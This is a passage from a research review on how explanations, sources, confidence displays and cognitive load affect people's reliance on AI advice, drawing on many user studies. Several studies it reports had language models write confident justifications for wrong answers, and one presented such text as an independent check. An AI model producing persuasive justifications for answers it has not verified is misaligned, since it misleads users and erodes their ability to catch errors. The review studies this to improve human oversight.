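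Palod and colleagues also report "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 47.3% with the answer alone and between 40.9% and 43.9% with the four kinds of explanation. By this measure all four kinds helped a little, although the paper's abstract presents explanations as a cause of the problem.

The better display depends on how accurate the advisor is and how much harm its errors do. If the acceptance rates stayed the same and the advisor were right 90% of the time, people would judge correctly 72% of the time with the trace and 66% with two-sided text, because two-sided text leads them to reject more right answers. Per hundred answers, they would accept 5.4 wrong ones with the trace and 4.7 with two-sided text. On these figures, an organisation would prefer two-sided text only if it considered accepting a wrong answer far worse than rejecting a right one.

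Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem. Their accuracy varied with what they said:

| Participant's familiarity with the problem | Answer only | Trace | Summary | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the answer immediately | 80.0% | 63.6% | 79.2% | 76.9% | 61.5% |
| Might solve it with more time | 47.4% | 61.7% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
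| Could not solve it | 46.7% | 58.9% | 57.0% | 51.2% | 56.7% |

People who thought they might solve the problem with more time did best with two-sided text, plausibly because they could follow an objection and perhaps check it. People who could not solve the problem did slightly better with the trace. People who already knew the answer did best with no explanation and worst with two-sided text, possibly because the objections made them doubt a correct answer. These subgroups are probably small, especially the people who already knew the answer, because recruitment was meant to limit their number.

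### Explanations, sources and contradictions

A larger experiment had a similar result with one-sided explanations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Participants saw answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta, half of them wrong, and never learned which. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The researchers generated the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong.

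| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Without any additions, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, so their d′ was negative. This happened because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong, and the wrong answers to such questions tend to sound natural.

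Explanations increased agreement with right answers by 11.0 points and with wrong answers by 4.6 points. Overall accuracy therefore rose by about three points, but Kim and colleagues do not report that difference as significant. The safest interpretation is that explanations made people more willing to accept answers in general and had at most a small effect on their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

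Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, and this difference was significant. Adding an explanation beside the sources raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, which undid much of the benefit. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which people cannot count on with an ordinary chatbot. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. People chose for themselves whether to click, so some of this gap may arise because those who were already suspicious were more likely to do so.

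Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the Brazil example, the text first claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, which is roughly half. People could spot the contradictions without outside knowledge, but they still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance in particular questions, so the wrong answers to those three questions may also have been easier to recognize as wrong. Still, many participants gave the contradictions as their reason for disagreeing.

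### How sure people are of a model's answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct, a finer measure than whether they accepted it. Participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on multiple-choice exam questions, and from a version of GPT-4o on trivia, all of which have since been replaced by newer models. The researchers also extracted each model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer, which chatbots do not normally display.

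They examined the calibration and discrimination of these estimates. Calibration here means that the estimates match the actual success rate, so 70% of the answers rated 70% likely to be right are right. This differs from calibrated reliance, because someone who rates every answer at 60% when 60% of them are right is perfectly calibrated in this sense but cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

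On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models. Their discrimination was between 0.59 and 0.60 for all three models, while the models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. If the bell-curve model holds, these figures correspond to a d′ of roughly 0.3 for people and at least 0.9 for the models. The models' internal confidence thus contained useful information about their errors that their ordinary explanations did not convey.

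Longer explanations made people more confident. In a further experiment, the researchers had the models write long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short ones (24 to 34 words) and bare statements of about nine words, such as that the model was somewhat sure of its answer. Confidence rose with each step in length, but discrimination was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements, and the statistics moderately favour no difference. In signal detection terms, length changed people's threshold for trusting an answer but not their sensitivity to whether it was right.

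People did give lower estimates when a text began by expressing doubt, whether or not the doubt was justified. To simulate an aid that expresses doubt when it has reason to, Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgements where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Both calibration and discrimination improved. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reaches a compatible result with a mathematical model, in which a less accurate advisor can lead to better decisions than a more accurate one if its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

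Participants became better at telling right advice from wrong, but this did not make their own answers more accurate. Most lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model was right on 39% of those questions.

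### Why explanations might make people readier to agree

Researchers most often suggest fluency as the cause. Kim and colleagues argue that people without the time or knowledge to check an explanation judge it by surface qualities, and language models write smoothly whether or not they are right. Palod and colleagues add that developers train these models to produce responses people like. Neither experiment varied fluency separately. The results for reasoning traces fit this account less well. The traces are rambling and repetitive and often double back, yet people accepted nearly as many answers with them as with polished one-sided text. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues described earlier, making the text extremely persuasive did not raise agreement further either.

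The evidence for length is stronger because Steyvers and colleagues varied it directly. An explanation may also satisfy people enough that they stop asking questions. In Kim and colleagues' study, when Theta was right, 71.4% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question after an answer without an explanation, compared with 28.2% after an answer with one. The drop was nearly as large when Theta was wrong.

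Another proposal is that when a system seems to have reasoned about its recommendation, people may feel that it is partly responsible for the outcome and check less carefully. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, examined this by asking 200 people to judge whether used cars were worth more than $15,000. Each person made twelve judgements and could revise each one after seeing an AI's estimate. About half the participants also saw SHAP scores for the car's features, so the study did not involve text from a language model. The researchers altered some of the input data so that the AI was wrong half the time.

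Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and how competent the AI seemed, and how far it was responsible for the outcomes. The researchers fitted a statistical model of how these ratings related to harmful switches, where someone gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. Three paths led from perceived transparency to harmful switches:

| Path from perceived transparency to harmful switches | Standardised effect |
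|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through belief in the AI's competence | 0.796 × 0.265 = 0.211 |
| Through holding the AI responsible | 0.664 × 0.327 = 0.217 |
| Total | 0.173 |

On this account, seeing how the AI works helps people catch its errors, but it also makes the AI seem competent and responsible, which more than cancels the benefit. None of the three direct effects was significant for useful switches, where someone replaced a wrong answer with the AI's right one.

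The experiment gives this explanation only modest support. The researchers randomly assigned who saw the SHAP scores, but they only measured people's perceptions. Seeing the scores had a small effect on perceived transparency (0.192), and its correlation with harmful switches was 0.105, which could easily be chance in a sample of 200. The rest of the explanation relies on correlations between ratings and behaviour. People gave the ratings after making the twelve judgements, so their behaviour could also have influenced their ratings. Someone who had often deferred to the AI might justify it by calling the AI competent or holding it responsible for the result.

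### When stated trust matches performance

These experiments also show that people's ratings of an advisor can be a poor guide to how useful it is. In Kim and colleagues' study, an explanation without sources raised the rating of how well Theta justified its answer from 2.58 to 5.52 out of 7 when Theta was right, and from 2.81 to 5.51 when it was wrong. The ratings of explained answers were therefore almost the same whether the answers were right or wrong. When Theta gave sources but no explanation, people had something to check, and they rated right answers higher (4.45) than wrong ones (3.90).

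Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, which a different model had written after the fact, but for only 56.5% of the traces, which came from the model that gave the answer. They accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they did not. The reported accuracy implies that about 45% of the answers with helpful-seeming traces were wrong, compared with 56% of the others. People therefore relied on the feeling of having understood more than its weak link to correctness justified. They judged 55.8% of answers correctly when they found the trace helpful and 66.7% when they did not.

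People's ratings of an AI predict how much they rely on it somewhat better than they predict how well they judge its advice. Among Matschak and colleagues' participants, belief in the AI's competence correlated with both useful switches (0.17) and harmful ones (0.26). People who thought more highly of the AI tended to make more switches of both kinds, as one would expect if trust mainly affects how readily people accept advice.

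Trust ratings can appear to track performance when the advisor is much more accurate than the person, because people who agree with it more are then right more often. This no longer holds when the advisor is wrong half the time, as in the experiments by Kim, Palod and Matschak and their colleagues. Ratings can then track performance only if they depend on something that differs between right and wrong advice, such as a contradiction, an expression of doubt that matches the model's confidence, or a source that conflicts with the answer.

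All of these comparisons require knowing which recommendations were right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that many real decisions do not meet this condition. They imagine a hiker in fog, with a storm approaching, who asks an AI which of two paths to take. The AI recommends the shorter one. The hiker follows it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and is hurt. By every measure in this section, the hiker relied on the advice correctly, because the AI was right about the distance. But the hiker also had to decide whether to take the shorter path, wait for the fog to clear or turn back, and there is no answer key for calculating a d′ for that decision.

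## What does the extra text cost in time and effort?

An explanation gives people a basis for judging advice, but reading it uses attention they also need for the case. Psychologists who study teaching describe this problem with cognitive load theory. According to the theory, performance drops when a task and its presentation together overload working memory, the small store that holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment.

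Intrinsic load comes from the task, and it grows with the number of things a person must consider in relation to one another. Seven facts about someone's income are harder to weigh than two, partly because they interact: a 60-hour week suggests one salary for a surgeon and another for a cleaner. Experts experience less intrinsic load because they recognise a familiar combination as a single pattern. Extraneous load comes from how the information is presented. Repetition, irrelevant detail and facts scattered across a page add to it, and a designer can fix these problems without changing the task.

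A comment that explains how two facts combine lowers the intrinsic load because the reader has less to work out, but restating the profile in longer sentences only adds extraneous load.

Extraneous load seems to matter in professional work with chatbots. In *Precision Proactivity*, Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 34 finance professionals do a complex valuation with GPT-4o. They estimated intrinsic and extraneous load from the chat transcripts, using measures such as how coherently each message followed from the earlier conversation. Participants produced better work on the parts of the task where they used more of GPT-4o's text, and worse work where either load was high. The link was about three times as strong for extraneous load as for intrinsic load, and the best predictor of decline was GPT-4o changing the subject to another part of the task. Less experienced participants benefited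 more from the AI's text, but their work also suffered more from extraneous load.

These are correlations between estimates. Lepine and colleagues did not vary the load, and someone struggling with part of the valuation might have produced both a muddled conversation and poor work.

### When checking is worth the effort

Cognitive load theory explains why people can fail to use a text even when they try, but it explains less about people who don't try. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat checking as a choice in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. A person can accept the recommendation, which takes almost no effort, or engage with the task by solving it alone or verifying the advice. People weigh the effort and benefits of each option, mostly without noticing. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only if it makes checking substantially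 easier.

A simplified version fits in one line. If a check always finds the right answer, it is worth making when

(1 − q) × b > e

where q is the advisor's accuracy, b is what a correct answer is worth to the person, and e is the effort of checking, in the same units as b. An explanation can lower e, and higher stakes raise b. A better advisor makes the left side smaller, which is why the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's model check less as their AI improves.

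Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that earlier experiments found no benefit because the explanations they tested hardly changed the effort needed to check the AI's answer. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, reading an argument about a law-school admission question took roughly as much effort as answering the question, and judging whether a review was positive was so easy that an explanation could save little effort.

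The study used mazes to test the account on 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits. A simulated AI recommended one and was right 80% of the time. The explanation was the AI's route, drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

The first experiment used mazes of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 squares. When people saw only the recommendation, they overrelied more on the medium mazes than on the small ones. Adding the route made no detectable difference on either size, although the researchers had expected it to help on the medium mazes. On the largest mazes, it reduced overreliance and, in an unplanned analysis, also raised accuracy.

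The researchers then gave other participants the same route in words ("left, up, right" and so on). Overreliance was higher than with the drawn route, and no different from overreliance with the recommendation alone. The written route was complete and accurate, but matching it to the maze took so much work that it did not help. Making mistakes easier to see reduced overreliance further. When the drawn line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong recommendation, though only 15 people saw this version.

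Higher pay also reduced overreliance in another experiment, in which 114 people earned one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. Under the formula, a perfect check of an AI that is right 80% of the time is worth 0.2 cents at the lower rate and 10 cents at the higher one.

The last experiment measured how many credits participants would give up to get an explanation. They chose repeatedly between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the recommendation and earning less for solving one with an explanation. The researchers adjusted the lower offer after each choice to find the point where people were indifferent. They would give up about 17 more credits for a drawn route on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for a written one.

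The five experiments support the account well, but a maze is an unusually favourable case because people can check a route by seeing whether it crosses a wall. The justification for an income prediction allows no such check, since every comment in it can be true even though the prediction is wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that they used perfect explanations in a low-stakes game that some participants enjoyed.

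### When more effort does not settle the question

Many real decisions are hard because two answers remain plausible however long someone looks, whereas a patient person will eventually solve even a large maze. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of difficulty in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and pick each subject's profession from five options, including physician and surgeon. Participants saw an AI's prediction, and about half also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against it.

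The researchers focused on 14 biographies that the AI got wrong, and measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they answered without help. On the easiest ones, where more than 80% of unaided people chose the same profession, people who saw highlights agreed with the AI's mistakes less often. This benefit shrank as the biographies became more ambiguous and disappeared on the hardest ones (p = 0.039 for the change).

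This looks like the reverse of the maze result, where explanations helped only on the hardest problems. The two results are compatible if an explanation helps when it lets people check the answer with reasonable effort. A drawn route does this for a large maze, but highlighted words do it only for readers who already have a fair idea of the answer to compare them with. The evidence from the biographies is weaker, though. When Zhang and colleagues compared each group with people's unaided answers, the AI's mistakes misled both groups, and the difference between the groups was not significant at any level of difficulty.

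### Every comment at once, or one at a time

The first experiment by Li and colleagues shows that overload is hard to identify from results alone. In it, 134 participants made the income judgement described earlier. Another 150 judged whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, based on eight facts such as age, current charge and earlier crimes. The random forests that advised them were right 76% of the time on income and 62% on reoffending.

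Everyone saw the forest's prediction. One group saw nothing else, and a second also saw GPT-4's comments on all seven or eight facts at once. A third group received the comments one at a time in random order and marked whether they agreed with each. For each case, they had to read a randomly set minimum of one to three comments before they could stop. After 15 cases, neither way of presenting the comments had significantly changed accuracy, overreliance or underreliance on either task. With 40 to 61 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

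Li and colleagues suggest that the full set of comments may have overloaded people, and that those who read the comments one at a time may have missed the most useful ones because the order was random. They did not measure cognitive load, so overload is their interpretation.

Another possibility is that people skimmed. One of the published comments is about 40 words long, so seven like it would total about 280 words. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, reading them all would take 70 seconds a case, or more than 17 minutes for 15 cases. The median participant finished the whole study, including the training cases, in about 8 minutes. That median covers all three groups, so some people may have read everything, but many probably did not.

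Participants had little reason to do so, because the only reward beyond a base payment of $1.20 was a raffle for a $1 bonus, open to people who scored above 85%. That required at least 13 correct answers out of 15, and the advisor's own accuracy was well below that.

The comments may also have contained little useful information, since GPT-4 was only justifying the forest's predictions. Its instructions described the study's aim as increasing trust in AI advice. Shorter text would help people who are overloaded, but not people who have no reason to read it or who can't learn from it whether the advice is wrong. Li and colleagues showed fewer, better-chosen comments in their second experiment.

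### Measuring load directly

Cau (2025) points out that experiments on AI-assisted decisions rarely measure the load on the people deciding. The usual tool is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate things such as mental demand, effort and frustration. It is cheap and works with any task, but people normally complete it afterwards, so it records how the work felt overall.

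Eye trackers record signs of effort as it happens. Pupils widen as mental effort rises, long fixations on one spot suggest that spot is hard to process, and frequent eye jumps indicate searching or rereading. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) recommends such measures because they may register responses that questionnaires miss.

Eye measurements and people's own ratings of effort can disagree. *From Black Box to Transparency* compared displays for a self-driving car. When a display showed the car's sensor data and planned decisions, people's pupils were smaller and they spent less time fixating, which suggests lower mental load. But their median rating of their own effort went up.

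Brain activity is another measure of mental effort. *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance* (Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues, 2024) used electrodes to record it in 34 people as they labelled noisy pictures of objects. Participants had six seconds to choose one of four labels, and then saw an AI's choice. In one of the two sessions, they also saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI. The study estimated workload from the ratio of theta waves at the front of the head, which strengthen with mental effort, to alpha waves further back, which weaken.

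People were much worse at resisting the AI's mistakes on pictures that demanded more effort. Their odds of keeping a correct answer rather than adopting the AI's wrong one were about a tenth of those on low-effort pictures. People and the AI together did better than either alone on low-effort pictures, but worse than the AI alone on the others. Heatmaps had no significant effect in either case.

The workload figures come from when people first looked at the picture, before any advice appeared, so they measure the load of the task and not what the heatmap added to it. People also knew less about the high-effort pictures, so lack of knowledge may explain their overreliance as well as mental strain does. The method is also hard to apply to language-model explanations, because the EEG recordings ruled out text-based tasks.

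Most of the direct evidence on displays that contain text comes from questionnaires. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 22 general practitioners diagnose lung conditions with a conversational assistant that presented its reasoning as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. Doctors reported the lowest workload (NASA-TLX) with decision trees and took longest with flowcharts, but they trusted and preferred highlighted text. The format had no significant effect on accuracy, though there was little room for one because doctors were right 97.5% of the time with the more reliable version of the assistant and 95.5% with the less reliable one. Every format contained an explanation, so the experiment cannot show how much time and effort an explanation adds compared with having none.

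*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review of 20 papers on explanations, describes cases where explanations slowed people down and where several types at once increased their cognitive load. AI support can also make work feel easier. In *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness*, clinicians rated their load at 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 6 with an AI-supported report, and at 3.9 with ordinary referral information. They felt less hurried and less mentally stretched, but no more successful. The lower rating could mean that the report did useful work for them or that they examined the case less closely, and it is impossible to tell which from the rating alone.

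### Faster checking, more missed errors

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured time, workload, accuracy, trust and reliance in one experiment. Their 162 participants checked details that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. There were five per article, such as the location of the research and its main finding. The researchers made about 30% of the details wrong by asking a language model for plausible but incorrect ones.

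A third of the participants got the full article as a searchable document. Another third got the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, selected using BM25, a standard search-engine formula. The rest got an explanation from a language model that was given the article and instructed to justify the answer.

| Average result | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
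| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0–20) | 11.6 | 9.7 | 9.5 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Confidence in own judgement (1–5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Trust in the help itself (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| Usefulness of the help (1–5) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
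| Ease of use of the help (1–5) | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

Both kinds of short help saved time and reduced workload compared with the full article. Neither accuracy (p = 0.08) nor confidence differed significantly between the three groups. The explanation was the fastest, so it looks like the best choice on these measures.

The acceptance rates support the opposite conclusion. Because 70% of the answers were right, average accuracy and acceptance together determine how many wrong answers people accepted and how many right answers they rejected. The figures below are calculated from those averages, and the last two rows use the formulas for sensitivity (d′) and readiness to accept (c) from signal detection theory.

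| Per 100 answers, 30 of them wrong | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 | 6 | 18 |
| Right answers rejected | 6 | 11 | 1 |
| Share of wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| d′ | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| c | −0.35 | −0.07 | −1.15 |

People with explanations caught about half as many errors as people with passages. When Irons and colleagues analyzed the wrong answers separately, the explanation group was significantly less accurate than both other groups. This didn't show in average accuracy because people with explanations almost never rejected a right answer.

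The d′ values are nearly equal, though they come from group averages and are only approximate. They suggest that the explanations barely changed people's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice, and mostly made people much more willing to accept advice. If the advisor is right 70% of the time and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best value of c at this sensitivity is about −0.45. People with the full article were close to that value, those with passages were somewhat too strict, and those with explanations were far too lenient.

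The group given passages and the group given explanations rated their workload almost the same (9.7 and 9.5, a difference well within chance), but the passage group caught 81% of the errors and the explanation group 40%. Passages spared people the search through the article but left them to compare the text with the answer, while explanations made that comparison for them too. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) draws the same distinction between cues that make an answer easier to verify and cues that make it look more authoritative.

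Reducing effort is a poor goal in itself for a decision aid, because an aid can do that by stopping people from checking. More effort isn't a reliable sign of checking either. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, people who read the most persuasive text took longer to answer and were no more accurate.

Whether the time saved is worth the errors depends on how serious the errors are. Over 100 answers, the explanation group would finish about 13 minutes sooner than the passage group. It would also accept 12 more wrong answers and keep 10 more right ones. That saves roughly one minute per extra error, which might be acceptable in a rough first sort of documents but hardly in a medical review.

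Two features of the experiment could have pushed the results in opposite directions. Participants were told that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but the model was instructed to justify the answer. People therefore had good reason to treat the text as an independent second opinion, and an honest description might have made them warier. The researchers also excluded responses to an article when a participant had barely opened the help. People often ignore such help when they are free to, as did the majority in Kim and colleagues' study who never opened a source. With passages, people may therefore catch fewer errors in practice than they did in this experiment.

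Explanations also reduced accuracy mainly on the more complex answers. For short facts, such as where the research took place, accuracy was similar with all three kinds of help. For lists and summaries, such as the threats to an animal or the main finding, people with explanations accepted far more answers and were less accurate than people with the full article. Passages also seemed to do slightly worse than the article on these answers, though not significantly, and they made people more inclined to reject answers. This analysis was exploratory, but a plausible reason is that three paragraphs may not contain everything a summary draws on. Irons and colleagues therefore favour passages for simple facts and suggest sending people to the whole document for answers that combine information from several places.

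## Which kinds of content help people check the advice?

The experiment by Irons and colleagues suggests that a text's content matters independently of how much effort the text takes to read. A language model can supply several kinds of content, and each lets a reader check something different.

| Content | What a reader can verify with it | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | Whether sources on the question exist and what they say, once the reader has gone through them | Which parts matter, and whether the search missed something |
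| Quoted evidence | Whether the quoted words support the claim | Whether the source is reliable and the selection fair |
| Reasoning | Whether each step follows from the one before | Whether the facts it starts from are true |
| Verdict | Only whether it matches the reader's own answer | Everything that led to it |
| Confidence | Nothing about the case; it suggests which answers deserve a check | Which of the answers with the same figure are wrong |
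| Opposing arguments | Whether either side makes a mistake that the reader can spot | Which side is right, if both sound plausible |

### Sending people only the doubtful cases

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested all six on one task. They asked people to judge whether single sentences written by Google's chatbot were factually accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters had checked each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer.

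The advisor was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers trained to check facts. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotes, explained whether the quotes supported each claim, and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, threw out runs with formatting faults, and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict. Because there were only two possible verdicts, this share was always between 0.5 and 1. It tracked the advisor's accuracy fairly well.

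The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual online workers, who were not selected for fact-checking skill, were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote of the five or six people who judged each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. The researchers then used the AI's verdict where its confidence was above 0.62 and the majority vote elsewhere. This combination was right 89.3% of the time, significantly better than the AI alone (p = 0.012).

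The rule sent 280 sentences to people, or 14.6% of the total. On those sentences the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the people's vote 71.3%. The gain is the share of cases sent to people multiplied by their advantage on those cases:

0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 percentage points

The same figures imply that on the other 1,638 sentences, the AI was right about 92% of the time and people about 82%. People were less accurate overall but still improved the results, because they received only the sentences on which the AI was right little more than half the time.

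Cohen and colleagues had tried a similar rule on the answers of 20 students, a much smaller test than this one. This test shares one of the earlier test's weaknesses, because Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 for giving one of the best results on these sentences and did not try it on new ones. The gain is therefore probably slightly overstated, although a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone.

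### Nine displays for the same sentences

The researchers next asked whether the AI could help people with the doubtful sentences, on which it was less accurate than people. They tested ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked without help and was right 67.3% of the time on the 280 sentences, counting individual answers rather than votes.

The other nine groups each saw a different selection from the AI's output. One got only the search queries and results, and one got the results plus the quotes the AI had selected. Six got combinations of reasoning, verdicts and confidence, and the reasoning always came with the quotes. The last group saw a "debate" of two complete outputs side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not.

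Only search results with quotes raised accuracy significantly, to 73.3% (p = 0.023). Accuracy was 68.7% with search results alone and 64.9% with the debate, neither significantly different from accuracy with no help. Splitting the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right shows where the gain came from. The 45% in the table below is not in the paper but follows from the other figures in its row.

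| Display | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The accuracy identity reproduces the overall figure for quotes:

0.605 × 79.3 + 0.395 × 64.0 = 73.3

Quotes helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Reasoning with verdicts helped more when the AI was right, by about 15 points, but made people about 16 points worse when it was wrong, which cancelled most of the benefit. Adding a confidence figure to the reasoning and verdicts changed little. Even a verdict with a confidence figure and no reasoning made people significantly worse on the sentences the AI got wrong (p = 0.042).

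The harm from showing reasoning with verdicts is the best-supported result here (p < 0.001). The overall advantage of quotes is less certain, since a p-value of 0.023 would not be significant after correcting for nine comparisons. Overall accuracy was also not significantly higher with quotes than with reasoning and verdicts.

The best display also depends on the routing. If the rates in the table stayed the same, quotes alone would give higher average accuracy than the display with verdicts only if the AI was right on fewer than about 74% of the cases. At 90%, the display with verdicts would give about 82% accuracy and quotes alone 78%. Jain and colleagues found that some other displays did better than quotes on sentences where the AI was more confident. However, the AI's own verdict was even more accurate on those sentences, so there was little reason to ask people.

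The debate had no significant effect, whether the AI's main verdict was right or wrong. People may have ignored it, since it contained twice as much text as the next longest display. The researchers also had not trained the AI to argue both sides. For these reasons, the result is weak evidence against opposing arguments in general. The two-sided text that Palod and colleagues tested was a single short passage, and it did somewhat better.

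It is hard to call any of this overreliance, because Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by the AI's final verdict, which people who saw only quotes never saw. A fact-checking model may also find the right page and then misread it. Someone who believes the quote is then relying on something true, although the analysis counts the case as "AI wrong". The researchers acknowledge this and say that a more accurate measure would account for whether each intermediate step was correct. Their result could mean that people resisted the AI's mistakes, or that the quotes they saw were often accurate.

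All nine displays made people slower. Search results alone took the longest, probably because people had to find the relevant part themselves, but they brought no gain. The quotes came from the same searches, so their benefit seems to have come from having the relevant part already selected.

The researchers repeated three of the conditions with a bonus that doubled the hourly pay of anyone who reached 80% accuracy, but people who saw reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than people without help on the sentences that the AI had got wrong. On these sentences, people without help scored 67.1% with the bonus and 61.4% without it. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, by contrast, higher pay had reduced overreliance. With the bonus, quotes no longer gave a significant advantage (72.4%, against 68.9% with no help), so part of their value may lie in saving work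 that motivated people do anyway.

Finally, the researchers gave the quotes to a larger group to get enough answers per sentence for a vote. The vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and combining it with the AI's confident verdicts gave 91.3% accuracy on the whole set, two percentage points more than routing with unaided people (p = 0.001). But the larger group was open to everyone who had taken part before, while the unaided votes came from the first wave, so practice may explain some of the difference. In a later wave with practised raters, quotes brought no further gain.

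### Why a verdict may cancel the benefit of evidence

The people who saw reasoning and verdicts also saw the same kind of quotes as the people who saw quotes alone, but they may have stopped reading the quotes once they had an interpretation to read. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found signs of this among 208 crowdworkers who assessed an AI's verdicts on claims from fact-checking websites. Everyone could open two evidence documents inside the task. Some participants also got an explanation of the verdict, some got an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and the rest got only the verdict and a certainty figure.

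Participants said the evidence was the most useful information in every condition, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the evidence less often when they had an explanation, but still consulted it when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. Participants relied on the AI's explanations if they trusted it more and on the documents if they trusted it less. These findings are mostly based on what people said was useful, which may not be what improved their decisions.

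In a small pilot for the same study, the first three people who tried the task often read the documents so closely that they paid no attention to the AI's verdict or its reasons. Warren and colleagues then set a time limit and changed the question from whether the claim was true to whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research. Ignoring the AI made its advice harder to study, but it may be fine for someone who only wants the right answer.

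### Marking uncertainty

If an advisor's confidence scores are accurate, about 70% of the answers it rates at 70% are right, but the scores do not show which ones. They improve decisions only if they lead people to check some answers more carefully, or to rely on their own knowledge where the advisor is weak. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment in which confidence scores calibrated people's trust but did not make their decisions more accurate.

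Some parts of a language model's long answer may be less reliable than others, so a designer can mark uncertainty on the whole answer, on each argument or on each word. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested all three with 192 people, most of them graduates and none doing medical work. Each person answered eight hard medical questions with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which was right on four of them. Everyone saw the same answers, with links, and could search Google in a panel on the same page.

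A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty information. Another quarter saw one percentage for the whole answer, drawn as a bar. The third group saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a percentage on each. The remaining group saw individual words on a red background, which was darker for words the model had given a lower probability. A word with a probability of 0.8, for example, had an uncertainty of 20%.

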